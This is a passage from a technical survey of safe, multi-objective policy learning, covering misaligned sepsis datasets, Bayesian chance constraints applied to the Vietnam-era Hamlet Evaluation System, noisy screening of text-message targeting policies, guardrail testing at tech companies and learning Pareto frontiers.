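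Shengpu Tang and colleagues found this misalignment in 80 percent of the sepsis papers they examined, including their own earlier work, according to Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026). In their simulations, policies learned from misaligned data overtreated or undertreated patients in nearly half of all states and did not reduce deaths. Policies learned from correctly aligned data reduced deaths by 8 to 10 percent. Pairing each description with the treatment in the following window corrects the misalignment.

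Satija and colleagues built on the data preparation in a 2020 paper by Tang and others, so their study probably has the same flaw. They prepared their test patients' data the same way as their training patients' data, and Tang and colleagues warn that testing does not reveal the error in that case. Correcting the alignment and repeating the experiment would take little effort and could change both the policies and the clinicians' baseline.

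Fixed time steps can be misleading even when the alignment is correct. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), a simulated trial, found that policies trained on regular time steps adapt poorly when the intervals between decisions vary, as they do in a hospital. Evaluating these policies on records with the same regular steps cannot reveal this weakness.

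### Tests on new patients

Few researchers have tested learned sepsis policies in hospitals, and the studies of the AI Clinician were not designed to measure whether it saves lives. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is a protocol for an observational study in four intensive care units to confirm that the software works reliably. A planned follow-up, *AI Clinician XP2*, was to observe the system in real time with 64 participants. Its registry entry, last updated in February 2023, lists the status as unknown.

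A related question, when to start vasopressin, has reached a randomized trial. Doctors often add this vasopressor to another one. In 2025, Kalitmouttou and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the records of more than 14,000 patients to learn a rule for when to start it, and estimated that following the rule would reduce the odds of death by 19 percent. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such studies, uses this one to explain the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to account for a result. An odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to an E-value of about 1.46 when deaths are common. A hidden factor could therefore explain the entire benefit if it made the recommended treatment 1.46 times as likely and divided the risk of death by 1.46. Milder illness could be such a factor if doctors happened to follow the rule more often with less sick patients.

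HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) describes the trial, which randomized hospitals to recommend vasopressin at either a lower or a higher dose of other vasopressors. Among 3,959 patients, 31.8 percent died within 28 days under the lower threshold and 33.0 percent under the higher one, a difference the researchers did not count as a reduction. The trial compared two fixed thresholds and did not test the learned rule, so it does not refute the 2025 estimate, but it makes a large benefit from timing alone less likely. A gain as large as the one estimated for MO-SPIBB with equal weights would need its own trial before anyone relied on it.

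## A wartime security score revised under a Bayesian constraint

The sepsis records leave out some of the doctors' reasons for treatment. A fixed formula that uses only recorded inputs avoids this problem, but it always gives the same decision to cases with the same inputs, so the records never show what a different decision would have done. Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2025), in *Bayesian safe policy learning with chance constrained optimization*, study such a formula from the Vietnam War. They limit the risk of a new policy with a posterior distribution, whereas MO-SPIBB and MO-HCPI rely on confidence bounds. Each case involves a single decision, which makes the calculation much easier than in a sequential problem.

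### The Hamlet Evaluation System

Every quarter, the Hamlet Evaluation System gave each region a security score from 1 to 5. It condensed 169 military, political and socioeconomic indicators into 20 scores on subjects such as enemy military activity and public health. Decision tables then combined these scores in three stages, ending with a military, a political and a socioeconomic score that together determined the security score. A decision table lists the output for every combination of inputs. For example, the table for two inputs turns a 2 and a 3 into a 2. US Air Force commanders used the security score when choosing targets for air strikes, and regions with a score of 1 had the highest priority.

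Jia and colleagues use data from the last quarter of 1969, when commanders targeted 1,024 of the 1,954 regions. They look at three yes-or-no outcomes from January 1970, for each region's security, economy and civic society. According to the online supplement by Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2025), 53 percent of regions had the good outcome for security, 51 percent for the economy and 43 percent for civic society.

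The air strikes probably made these outcomes worse. Dell and Querubin, in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, compared regions just above and just below the system's rounding thresholds. They found that bombing increased insurgent activity, weakened local government and reduced noncommunist civic engagement. Jia and colleagues ask whether the military could have improved the scores with data it had at the time, without harming too many regions.

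The baseline is deterministic, so two regions with the same inputs always received the same score. MO-SPIBB would assign an infinite error to every score other than the baseline's and leave the system unchanged. Importance sampling also fails, because the baseline never takes the different actions that a new policy would take.

Jia and colleagues therefore extrapolate from regions with similar inputs but different scores. Their model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. One function describes the outcome under a score of 1, and four more describe the effect of each one-point increase. Every function has a prior mean of zero, so the expected effect of changing a score is zero before any data are observed. How far the model extrapolates depends on how smooth the functions are under the prior.

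### Average Conditional Risk

A policy that improves the average outcome can still harm some regions. Jia and colleagues measure this with the Average Conditional Risk, the share of the population in groups that do worse under the new policy than under the baseline. A group consists of all regions with the same inputs X. If θ stands for the unknown parameters of the model and u_π(X, θ) for a group's expected outcome under policy π, the risk is

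R(π, θ) = P_X( u_π(X, θ) < u_π_b(X, θ) )

Jia and colleagues give an example with two groups of equal size:

| | Gain in group A | Gain in group B | Average gain | Average Conditional Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy I | 4 | −2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Policy II | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Since θ is unknown, the Posterior Average Conditional Risk averages R(π, θ) over the posterior. The program maximizes the posterior expected outcome over policies whose posterior risk is at most ε. (In MO-SPIBB, ε limits change instead.) With ε at 0.1, the expected number of regions in harmed groups is at most 195 out of 1,954.

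Constraints of this kind, called chance constraints, are usually hard to handle because the probability depends on the policy in a complicated way. Jia and colleagues avoid this difficulty by changing the order of averaging. The expected share of regions harmed equals the average probability of harm across regions. Each region's probability depends only on its inputs and its new score, so the program can calculate it before searching for a policy.

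Let τ_k(x) be the change in expected outcome when a region with inputs x gets score k instead of its original score. For each region and each possible score, the program calculates

b_k(x) = posterior mean of τ_k(x)

r_k(x) = posterior probability that τ_k(x) < 0

With a set of draws from the posterior, b_k(x) is the average of τ_k(x) over the draws and r_k(x) is the share of draws in which it is negative. Let w_k(x) be 1 if the policy gives score k to regions with inputs x, and 0 otherwise. With n regions, the problem becomes

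maximize (1/n) Σ_i Σ_k w_k(x_i) b_k(x_i)

subject to (1/n) Σ_i Σ_k w_k(x_i) r_k(x_i) ≤ ε

Both lines are linear in w, so a standard solver can find the best decision table.

The constraint favors changes with a more certain benefit over those with a larger expected benefit. Suppose a population has two equal groups and the baseline policy treats nobody. In the first group, the posterior for the effect of treatment is normal with mean 10 and standard deviation 10, so the probability of harm is 16 percent. In the second, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation 0.32, so the probability of harm is below 0.1 percent. Treating everyone has an expected gain of 5.5 and a posterior risk of 8 percent. If the limit is 5 percent, the new policy can treat only the second group, and the expected gain falls to 0.5. Jia and colleagues recommend the constraint when avoiding harm to subgroups is crucial,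 but warn that it may be too conservative when only the overall average matters.

### Simulations and the learned scores

Jia and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with 50 to 500 observations, where the true effects are known. Treatment helped a quarter of the population and harmed the rest. A perfect policy would have gained only 0.125 on average over treating nobody, while the noise in each outcome had a standard deviation of 1 to 3. Policies learned from small samples could be worse than the baseline on average.

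Tighter limits lowered the true risk, as intended. A limit of about 0.05 also gave a higher average outcome than no limit, especially in small or noisy samples. This is probably because, without a limit, the program treats many people whose apparent benefit is only noise.

For the wartime data, Jia and colleagues first changed only the table that produces the final score. The results below are for the policy that maximizes regional security.

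| Original score | No limit (ε = 1) | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% raised | 46.5% raised | 13.8% raised |
| 3 | 100% raised | 94.5% raised | 1.4% raised, 3.4% lowered |

Nearly all other regions kept their scores, and no score changed by more than one point. Larger changes require more extrapolation, where the expected effect returns to the prior mean of zero and the uncertainty grows.

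Only the strictest of the three limits lowered any scores, even though a lower score makes a region more likely to be targeted. Jia and colleagues attribute this partly to a rule that better inputs must never lead to a worse score, which means the entries in the table cannot be set independently.

They also let the program change all the tables at once. There are about 10^105 possible combinations, so they used a random search instead of an exact solver. For all three outcomes, the resulting policies gave more weight to socioeconomic scores than the original system did.

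Nobody can test these policies, so the estimated gains depend on the model. Dell and Querubin's comparison suggests that fewer air strikes would have helped, which supports the general direction of the estimates, but the size of the gain is less certain. Jia and colleagues assume that one region's score does not affect another region's outcome, but commanders used the scores to set priorities. If almost every score of 3 had become a 4, commanders might have bombed many of the same regions anyway.

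### How the constraint differs from the joint requirement

Average Conditional Risk limits the share of groups harmed on one outcome. The joint requirement limits the probability that the average return falls short on any outcome. A policy can satisfy either one and violate the other, even when there is only one outcome.

Suppose a policy changes the scores of 10 percent of regions, all by the same unknown amount. If the change has a 40 percent probability of being harmful, the posterior risk is 0.4 · 10 = 4 percent, which is within a limit of 5 percent. Yet the probability that the overall average gets worse is 40 percent. A policy that is certain to help 90 percent of regions a lot and harm 10 percent slightly has a posterior risk of 10 percent, which exceeds the limit, even though the policy is certain to raise the average.

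Jia and colleagues also analyze each outcome separately and learn a different policy for each, so the policy for regional security has no constraint on the economy or civic society. Linear constraints for each outcome would be easy to add, but they would limit three separate averages and give no joint guarantee.

### Checking the joint requirement by simulation

Posterior draws also make it possible to check the joint requirement directly:

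1. Draw a complete model from the posterior. In the insulin example, this means a full set of transition probabilities and average rewards.
2. Calculate the returns of the new policy and the baseline on every objective in that model.
3. Count the draw as a success if no objective falls short by ζ or more.
4. Repeat this M times.

The share of successes estimates the posterior probability in the joint requirement:

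(1/M) Σ_m 1[ for all k, J_k(π, θ_m) − J_k(π_b, θ_m) > −ζ ]

where θ_m is the model in draw m, and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The program adopts the new policy if this share exceeds 1 − δ, without the Hoeffding-based bound that MO-SPIBB relies on.

Suppose that in 2,000 draws the new doses fall short on glucose control 100 times and on lows 100 times, including 60 draws in which they fall short on both. Each objective is safe with probability 0.95, but at least one falls short in 140 draws, so the joint probability is 0.93 and the policy fails a joint requirement of 0.95. The simulation error in the joint probability is about 0.6 percentage points, and more draws would reduce it.

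The joint probability depends on how often the failures coincide. It is lowest if they never do and highest if they always do.

| Objectives, each safe with probability 0.95 | Lowest joint probability | If independent | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The intersection-union principle, which lets MO-HCPI run every test at the full δ, does not help here because the posterior probability that this particular policy falls short must include every way it could do so.

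A correct count needs a joint model of all the objectives. A Markov decision process provides one for errors in the transition probabilities, because every objective uses the same probabilities. If an analyst fits a separate model to each outcome, as Jia and colleagues do, the posteriors do not show how the errors are related. Combining their draws at random would treat the errors as independent. A cautious analyst can instead divide δ among the objectives, as with separate confidence bounds.

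If the program uses the same draws to choose among many policies and to check the chosen one, it may pick a policy that passes by luck. Using fresh draws for the final check fixes this and, unlike using held-out data, requires no additional patients.

### Why finding the best policy is hard in sequential problems

Checking one policy is cheap, but finding the best policy that passes is much harder. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, study a related problem with one objective and no baseline:

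maximize y subject to P( J(π) ≥ y | D ) ≥ 1 − δ

The solution is the policy with the highest return guaranteed with probability 1 − δ. Delage and Mannor show that the problem can be solved efficiently for some forms of uncertainty but is highly intractable for others. It is NP-hard in general, as Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024) note in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

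The linear method of Jia and colleagues doesn't work here for two reasons. First, decisions interact. The effect of a lunch dose depends on the dinner dose, so the program can't calculate the benefit and risk of each choice in advance. Second, the constraint applies to the total return, and the probability that a total falls short is not an average of separate probabilities.

The second problem remains even if the program only has to mix two safe policies. Suppose there are 20 equally likely models. Policy A loses 10 in the first model and gains 1 in the other 19, while policy B loses 10 in the second model and gains 1 in the other 19. Each falls short with probability 5 percent. Choosing between A and B by coin toss has an expected loss of 4.5 in each of the first two models, so it falls short with probability 10 percent. The safe policies therefore do not form a convex set, which rules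 out the standard efficient methods.

Exact methods treat the problem as a mixed-integer program, with yes-or-no variables for the policy and a separate set of values for each model. Steimle (2021) notes in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* that such methods had been limited to small problems.

A common approximation is to build a set that contains the true model with high probability and plan for the worst model in it. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) does this with a confidence region based on the observed history. The Bayesian version uses a credible region, a set with a posterior probability of at least 1 − δ.

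Lobo and colleagues show that credible regions are larger than necessary. A region has to allow for errors in every direction at once, but only errors that lower the return matter for a given policy. By their formula, with plenty of data, 50 states and 95 percent confidence, the region is about five times too wide in at least one direction. This factor grows roughly with the square root of the number of states.

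Lobo and colleagues use a single decision to show that planning for the worst model in the credible region can give too low a guarantee. The decision has three possible results, two worth 0.25 and one worth −1, and the posterior mean probability of the bad result is about 5 percent. At 80 percent confidence, this method guarantees a return of only 0.025. The correct guarantee from the posterior is about 0.15, although Lobo and colleagues give 0.17.

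Their own algorithm works directly from posterior draws instead of constructing a region. For each state and action, it calculates the reward plus the discounted value of the next state in every draw, and takes a low percentile of the results. In each state, it then chooses the action for which this percentile is highest, and it repeats the process until the values settle. If the percentile is δ divided by the number of states, the calculated value is a lower bound on the return with posterior probability at least 1 − δ.

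The table shows the return that each method's policy reached in 95 percent of test models, for an inventory problem with 30 states and a pest-control problem with 50.

| Method | Inventory | Pest control |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile algorithm | 458 | −4,577 |
| Best credible region | 454 | −5,408 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 0 | −9,127 |

The advantage over credible regions is small for inventory and substantial for pest control. But the test models came from the same posterior as the training models, so the experiment does not test what happens when the prior is wrong.

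The percentile algorithm maximizes a guaranteed return and does not compare policies with a baseline. A program could use it or MO-SPIBB to propose policies, then count posterior draws to check which policies meet the joint requirement. This may miss the best policy, but the check applies to any policy the program proposes.

### What a wrong prior does to the guarantee

Suppose the physician's usual dose causes a low 2 percent of the time, and the records contain 20 uses of a new dose with no lows. An analyst with a flat prior, which treats every risk from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, calculates a 35 percent probability that the new dose is no riskier than the usual one. Another analyst, whose prior has a mean risk of 0.5 percent and carries as much weight as 200 earlier uses, calculates a probability of 99 percent.

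If the true risk is 5 percent, 20 uses have a 36 percent chance of producing no lows, and the second analyst would then adopt the harmful dose under a 95 percent requirement. The failure rate in this environment is therefore 36 percent instead of 5 percent. More data reduces the disagreement. After 200 uses without a low, both analysts' probabilities are above 95 percent.

More data would not necessarily help with the security scores. Lobo and colleagues assume that the prior's influence disappears as records accumulate, which requires records of every action in every state. A deterministic baseline never provides these. In simulations by Jia and colleagues that lacked such records, smoother priors led to more extrapolation and a higher true risk.

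Jia and colleagues also repeated the wartime analysis with smoother and less smooth priors. The smoother prior raised scores by more, but every version gave less weight to military factors and more to socioeconomic ones. That makes the direction of the result more credible than its size. Anyone using a posterior guarantee should also test several priors, including at least one pessimistic one, since a policy that passes only under an optimistic prior has little support from the data.

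Confidence bounds do not require a prior, but they are often too wide to be useful. In the inventory problem, for example, the Hoeffding-based policy had a return of zero.

Confidence bounds cannot replace a prior where the data contain no alternatives, because a confidence method also needs an assumption to draw conclusions about scores that the system never gave. This assumption is usually a fixed limit on how quickly the effect of a decision can change between similar cases. If the analyst sets that limit too low, the guarantee can fail, as it does with a prior that is too smooth.

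## Text-message targeting chosen from 2,949 policies

The wartime records don't include what would have happened under a different score. A randomized experiment avoids this problem because chance decides who gets which treatment. Safe noisy policy learning (SNPL) uses data from such experiments to choose among thousands of candidate policies. Cho and colleagues built it for problems with one decision per person, such as which app users should get text messages. More messages may keep more people using the app, but each one costs money.

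### A separate tolerance for each guardrail outcome

The user names a goal outcome to maximize and one or more guardrail outcomes, which must not get worse by more than a set margin. If V_j(π) is the average of outcome j under policy π, SNPL has to satisfy

P( for some guardrail j, V_j(π̂) < (1 + w_j) V_j(π_b) ) ≤ α

where π̂ is the policy it returns and π_b the baseline. Here α is the failure probability, since Cho and colleagues use δ for something else. The tolerance w_j is zero or negative. If 40 percent of users stay under the baseline and w_j is −0.05, at least 38 percent must stay under the new policy. For a cost the limit is a ceiling, so a tolerance of −0.5 lets the cost rise by up to 50 percent.

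This is a joint guarantee in the confidence reading. Each outcome's slack is proportional to its baseline value, whereas Satija and colleagues apply a single ζ to all objectives. The guarantee covers the goal outcome only if the user also lists it as a guardrail.

### Why choosing and testing on the same data is a problem

If 2,949 policies all had the same effect as the baseline and their estimates were independent, the highest estimated improvement would typically be about 3.5 standard errors above zero. A test at the 10 percent level requires only 1.28, so the best-looking policy would almost certainly pass. Real candidates overlap, which makes the bias smaller, but selection still favors policies whose estimates are high by chance. Zrnic and Jordan (2020), in *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability*, call this the winner's curse.

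One remedy is to split the data, as MO-HCPI does. Because the test then uses only half the data, the chosen policy needs an estimated gain of about 1.8 full-dataset standard errors to pass. The policy is also chosen using only half the data, and when effects are small, a policy that looks safe in one half often fails in the other.

The other remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of bounds. With two guardrails, 2,949 policies require 5,898 bounds, most of them for policies that nobody would have chosen. Each policy then needs a gain of about 4.1 standard errors on both outcomes.

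*The Cram Method for Efficient Simultaneous Learning and Evaluation* (Jia, Imai and Li, 2024) avoids splitting the data by going through it in batches, repeatedly training a policy and testing it. Cho and colleagues point out that this method handles a single outcome and does not ensure that the final policy meets any limit.

### Noisy screening and the corrected error level

SNPL uses the whole dataset both to choose and to test:

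1. For each policy in turn, calculate a lower bound on V_j(π) − (1 + w_j) V_j(π_b) for every guardrail. The lowest of these bounds is the policy's score.
2. Add random noise to the score and keep the policy if the result exceeds a threshold, which is zero plus some noise of its own.
3. Stop after keeping η policies, or at the end of the list.
4. Recalculate the bounds for the policies kept, jointly and at a stricter error level α′.
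5. Among the policies whose bounds are all above zero, return the one with the highest estimated goal outcome. If there are none, return the baseline.

The noise makes the screening stable, a concept from differential privacy, the study of how to publish results without revealing any one person's data. A procedure is ε-stable if replacing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A list of surviving policies that ignored the data would need no correction. If no single record matters much, the list cannot depend much on chance variation in the dataset, so a modest correction is enough to remove the bias.

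The corrected level is

α′ = (α − δ) · exp( −nε²/2 − ε √( n ln(2/δ) / 2 ) )

where n is the number of people and δ a small part of α, set aside for datasets on which the list depends unusually strongly. Cho and colleagues set ε to γ/√n, which makes n cancel. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01,

α′ = 0.09 · exp(−0.005 − 0.163) ≈ 0.076

The algorithm picks the δ that makes α′ largest. Here δ is about 0.0013, which gives a level of 0.081. Less noise would mean a larger γ and a stricter test. At γ = 0.5, the level falls to about 0.035.

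In return for this small loss, SNPL tests far fewer policies. With ten policies and two guardrails, it needs 20 bounds at a level of 0.081 instead of the Bonferroni method's 5,898 at 0.1. Under the finite-sample bounds described below, the Bonferroni method needs about 1.9 times as many people for the same margin of error.

As with MO-HCPI, the final test needs to correct for the number of policies but not for the number of guardrails. Dropping the correction for guardrails would reduce the number of people needed by about 12 percent.

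### Finite-sample and asymptotic bounds

Cho and colleagues offer two versions of the lower bound. The first is valid at any sample size. It weights each outcome by one over the probability of the treatment the person received, which is importance sampling for a single decision, and applies an empirical Bernstein inequality:

estimated gap − σ̂ √( 2L / n ) − 3RL / n, with L = ln( 3m / (2α′) )

σ̂ is the standard deviation of the gap across people, and m is the number of bounds. R equals (2 + w_j)/c, where c is the smallest probability of any treatment. If each of two treatments has probability 1/2 and w_j is zero, R is 4. With 20 bounds, the last term is then 0.071 for 1,000 people and 0.006 for 12,000. On an outcome scored from 0 to 1, a policy tested on 1,000 people would need an estimated gain of more than 0.07 even if the data had no noise.

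The second version drops that term. It uses a doubly robust estimator, which has less variance, and assumes the estimates are normally distributed. It also simulates the errors of all the bounds jointly. Policies that treat nearly the same people have nearly the same errors, so the simulation gives a smaller margin than Bonferroni's. This version's guarantee is asymptotic: it holds only in the limit of large samples.

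### The test on company data

The main test uses a large consumer technology company's experiment that assigned each person to one of two treatments with equal probability. The baseline gives everyone the first treatment. The goal was to raise user retention, which was also a guardrail with no loss allowed, and the cost of messages could rise by up to 50 percent. Most of the experiment's approximately 1.2 million observations went into building the 2,949 candidate policies, which roughly form a Pareto frontier. About 13,000 remained for choosing and testing.

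Cho and colleagues ran 300 simulations at each sample size, drawing people with replacement from the 13,000. They set α to 0.1 and kept at most ten policies. They compared SNPL with a Bonferroni correction and with three split-sample methods, which used 25, 50 or 75 percent of the data to choose a policy.

With the finite-sample bounds and 12,000 people, SNPL found a safe improvement in 99.3 percent of runs, compared with 34 percent for the best alternative, and its average gain in retention was 150 percent larger. With the asymptotic bounds and 1,000 people, SNPL succeeded in roughly 90 percent of runs and the best alternative in 60 percent. With 4,000 people, the Bonferroni method achieved the larger gain because its bounds were now narrow enough to let it choose among all the policies.

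SNPL and Bonferroni never returned a policy that broke a limit. The split-sample methods with asymptotic bounds had error rates below 10 percent for samples above 500, but in smaller samples the rate reached 44 percent for the version that used 75 percent of the data to choose a policy. With a sample of 500, that version tests its policy on only 125 people, too few to rely on a large-sample approximation. The 44 percent is calculated only over runs that returned a new policy, whereas the guarantee covers all runs.

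All these error rates depend on "true" values that Cho and colleagues estimated from the same experiment. For some policies, the estimated distance from a limit was less than 1 percent of its standard error, so the actual value could easily be on either side. An error rate of zero means that SNPL's choices agreed with the estimates, which is weaker evidence than a test against known effects.

### How much the screening contributes

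At these settings, the screening step gives every policy practically the same chance of surviving, because the noise it adds is far larger than the scores. The noise has to be large enough to hide the influence of any one person, and it grows with the number of policies kept. At n = 12,000, the formulas give a noise scale of about 63 for the threshold and 125 for each score, while the scores can hardly exceed 1. The algorithm typically fills its ten places from the first 20 or 30 policies on the list, and Cho and colleagues describe the survivors as a random subset. They expect the screening to favor safe policies in large datasets, but reducing the noise scale for the scores to 0.1 would take about 19 billion people.

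SNPL probably succeeded here because acceptable policies were common. If, in 99.3 percent of runs, a random ten includes at least one policy that passes, then on average at least 39 percent of the candidates must be able to pass. An analyst could do about as well by picking ten policies at random before looking at the test data. Picking them this way needs no stability correction, so α could stay at 0.1.

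The company also had the better option of choosing one policy using the observations that went into building the candidates. Those observations can't provide a fair test, but all 13,000 remaining people could then go into a single test of the chosen policy, with no correction for selection. The split-sample methods in the comparison instead divided the 13,000 again.

### Results with clearer signals

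SNPL did much worse on synthetic data, where the true effects are known. Cho and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with two outcomes and required the first outcome to improve and the second to stay above 90 percent of its baseline. The weakest signal was 0.137 standard errors, compared with about 0.002 in the company data at the same sample size. All methods used the asymptotic bounds, and none made an error.

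| Method | Success rate, 2,500 policies | Average gain | Success rate, 500 policies | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.543 | 0.036 | 0.626 | 0.050 |
| Split, 25% to choose | 0.513 | 0.051 | 0.466 | 0.046 |
| Split, 50% to choose | 0.396 | 0.040 | 0.400 | 0.038 |
| Split, 75% to choose | 0.206 | 0.018 | 0.206 | 0.017 |
| SNPL | 0.200 | 0.024 | 0.186 | 0.021 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that SNPL suits large sets of policies with weak signals. But the near-random screening suggests that a small random draw often contained no policy that could pass. SNPL's success rate hardly changes with the number of candidates, as one would expect if it depends on the share of good ones. Before using SNPL, an analyst should therefore consider how common acceptable policies are likely to be, as well as how noisy the data are.

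The choice of correction matters less when there are few candidates. Kim, Byun and Jang (2026), in *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*, simulated a ride-hailing company choosing among 8 to 16 ways to allocate driver incentives across zones. The guardrail protected service in the zones with the longest waits. In the scenario where only those zones could lose out, a rule that treated the estimates as exact broke the guardrail in 16 percent of its selections. A Bonferroni rule never broke it in 3,275 selections and gained 158 trips per half-hour on average. Bounds that allowed for correlation between candidates gained 176 trips and broke the guardrail in 2 of 3,571 selections.

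Kim and colleagues also study spillovers, which SNPL assumes do not occur. An incentive in one zone can draw drivers from neighboring zones, so one zone's treatment affects another's outcome. When their model left out some of these spillovers, all the bounds held at once in only 56 to 82 percent of runs, instead of the intended 95 percent, under most of the patterns they tried. Text messages could cause the same problem if a user who returns to an app brings friends back too.

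### How technology companies test guardrails

Most online experiments test one finished change, so they don't need to correct for choosing among several candidates. Companies differ in what they require of a guardrail. Schultzberg's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* reports that new teams at Spotify often start with an inferiority test, which blocks a change only if the data show significant harm. Within a year, almost all of them move to a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that any harm is smaller than a set margin.

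Suppose a change lowers sales by 2 percent, and the estimate has a standard error of 2 percent. An inferiority test at the 5 percent level lets the change through 74 percent of the time. A non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 percent lets it through less than 2 percent of the time. But the stricter test would block a harmless change 87 percent of the time, and reducing that rate to 20 percent would take about 25 times as many people.

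*Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Meta, reports that teams often give up on non-inferiority tests for this reason. The paper covers changes that should not affect users, such as software upgrades, and says most platforms approve such a change if the confidence interval for its effect includes zero. Under that rule, a small, noisy experiment is more likely to pass than a large, precise one. Airbnb partly fixed this by requiring the estimated loss to stay within a threshold and the standard error to be below a fraction of that threshold, such as 0.8 (InfoQ, 2021). A change whose true loss equals the threshold would still meet the first condition about half the time.

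Alcain and colleagues propose to limit the expected loss instead, counting gains as zero. For an estimated effect m with standard error s, and a flat prior, the expected loss is

s φ(m/s) − m Φ(−m/s)

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. If the estimated effect is zero, the expected loss is 0.4 percent with a standard error of 1 percent and 1.2 percent with a standard error of 3 percent. A limit of 1 percent would block only the noisier experiment. That limit reproduced all the decisions of an expert committee on 17 past experiments, although they chose it to fit those decisions and only three of the 17 were rejections. It also differs from a limit on the probability of harm, since a change that is certain to cost 0.9 percent would pass.

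Spotify tests several guardrails with the same intersection-union logic as the single-candidate test in MO-HCPI. Under the rule in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024), a change ships only if at least one success metric improves significantly, every guardrail passes its non-inferiority test, no metric shows significant harm, and the experiment passes its validity checks. Each guardrail is tested at the full α. Only the success metrics split α, because improvement on any one of them is enough. With α = 0.05, two success metrics and ten guardrails, each success metric is tested at 0.025. Dividing α by all twelve metrics would give 0.004, as Schultzberg (2026) notes in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*.

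Part of Schultzberg's argument for this rule does not apply to safe policy improvement. Schultzberg counts a launch as correct if a success metric truly improves, even when a guardrail passed by mistake, but under the joint requirement that launch is a failure. The rule still keeps the probability of such a mistake at or below α, for the same reason that MO-HCPI can test a single candidate at the full δ.

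Such mistakes would have many opportunities to occur. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports that only about 12 percent of experiments find an improvement worth shipping in the two parts of the company that run about 80 percent of its experiments. In *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back*, Rydberg (2026) attributes the rollbacks to guardrails that detected harm, but elsewhere in the article the 42 percent also includes changes that only failed to improve their target, so the share that worsened a guardrail metric is unclear.

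Selection bias returns when a team keeps revising a change until it passes, because each version adds to the risk. Repeating MO-HCPI every month at a clinic adds risk in the same way. Alcain and colleagues call the bias from repeated revision the "safe" winner's curse. They plan to counter it by pulling each estimate toward the average of past experiments, and pulling noisier estimates more strongly.

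## Learning the Pareto frontier and testing policies from it

The 2,949 candidates in the text-message test roughly formed a Pareto frontier, the set of policies that no other policy dominates. The goal of much research on multiple objectives is to find this frontier, because it gives the user a range of trade-offs to choose from instead of a single improvement on the baseline.

### Safe policies and Pareto-optimal policies

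Suppose the insulin program is considering four new policies, and their true values are known. Higher is better on both objectives.

| Policy | Glucose control | Avoiding lows | At least as good as the baseline on both | Pareto-optimal | Weighted sum (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 5 | – | No | 15 |
| A | 9 | 3 | No | Yes | 21 |
| B | 7 | 6 | Yes | Yes | 20 |
| C | 4 | 9 | No | Yes | 17 |
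| D | 6 | 5.5 | Yes | No | 17.5 |

A, B and C are Pareto-optimal, but only B is also safe, because A causes more lows than the physician's doses and C gives worse glucose control. D is safe but not Pareto-optimal, since B beats it on both objectives. With a weight of 2 on glucose control and 1 on lows, the weighted sum selects A. It selects B only if the weight on glucose control is between 1 and 1.5 times the weight on lows.

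Some Pareto-optimal policies do not score highest under any choice of weights. If B were not on the list, D would be Pareto-optimal and the only safe improvement. But D would beat A only if the weight on glucose control were less than 0.83 times the weight on lows, and it would beat C only if that weight were more than 1.75 times the weight on lows, so no weights would make D beat both.

Randomizing fills this gap but creates another difficulty. A program that follows A with probability 0.4 and C otherwise has average values of 6 and 6.6, which dominate D. The mixture is safe on average even though A and C are both unsafe. However, such mixtures maximize the weighted score only when the weights are in the ratio 6 to 5, and A and C then have the same score as every mixture of them. A standard solver may therefore return A or C.

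Tchebycheff scalarisation avoids this by minimizing the largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable value on each objective. Here the best value is 9 on each objective, and with equal weights the method selects a mixture worth about 6.3 on both. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a smooth version of the method can reach every trade-off on the frontier of safe policies if the program may randomize.

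Removing the unsafe policies from an exact frontier would leave all the best safe ones. This is because if a policy is at least as good as the baseline on every objective, any policy that dominates it is too. Li and colleagues point out that this method fails when safety depends on something outside the objectives. For example, if B broke a separate limit on drug costs, D would be Pareto-optimal among the safe policies even though B dominates it.

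### Learning a frontier from fixed data

In practice, a program has to estimate the frontier. A common approach is to train one network that takes the user's weights on the objectives as an input, so that changing the weights changes the policy. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example, FP2.

FP2 learns from D4MORL, a collection of recorded runs from six simulated robot tasks with two or three objectives, such as speed and energy efficiency. Each run carries the weights that guided the policy behind it. The network learns to turn random noise into a short sequence of states and actions that suits given weights. If x is a recorded sequence and z_0 is noise, training uses points between them,

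z_t = (1 − t) z_0 + t x

and the network learns to predict the direction x − z_0 from z_t, the weights and the returns that followed. To act, FP2 starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in ten steps. The user supplies the weights, and the program always asks for the highest normalized return on every objective.

Training has three stages. The network first learns from a large and uneven set of runs. It then trains on the best ones, which Yang and colleagues select by taking all the runs that no other run dominates, then doing the same once more with the remaining runs. Finally, the network adapts to new weights or a new task using a small amount of new data.

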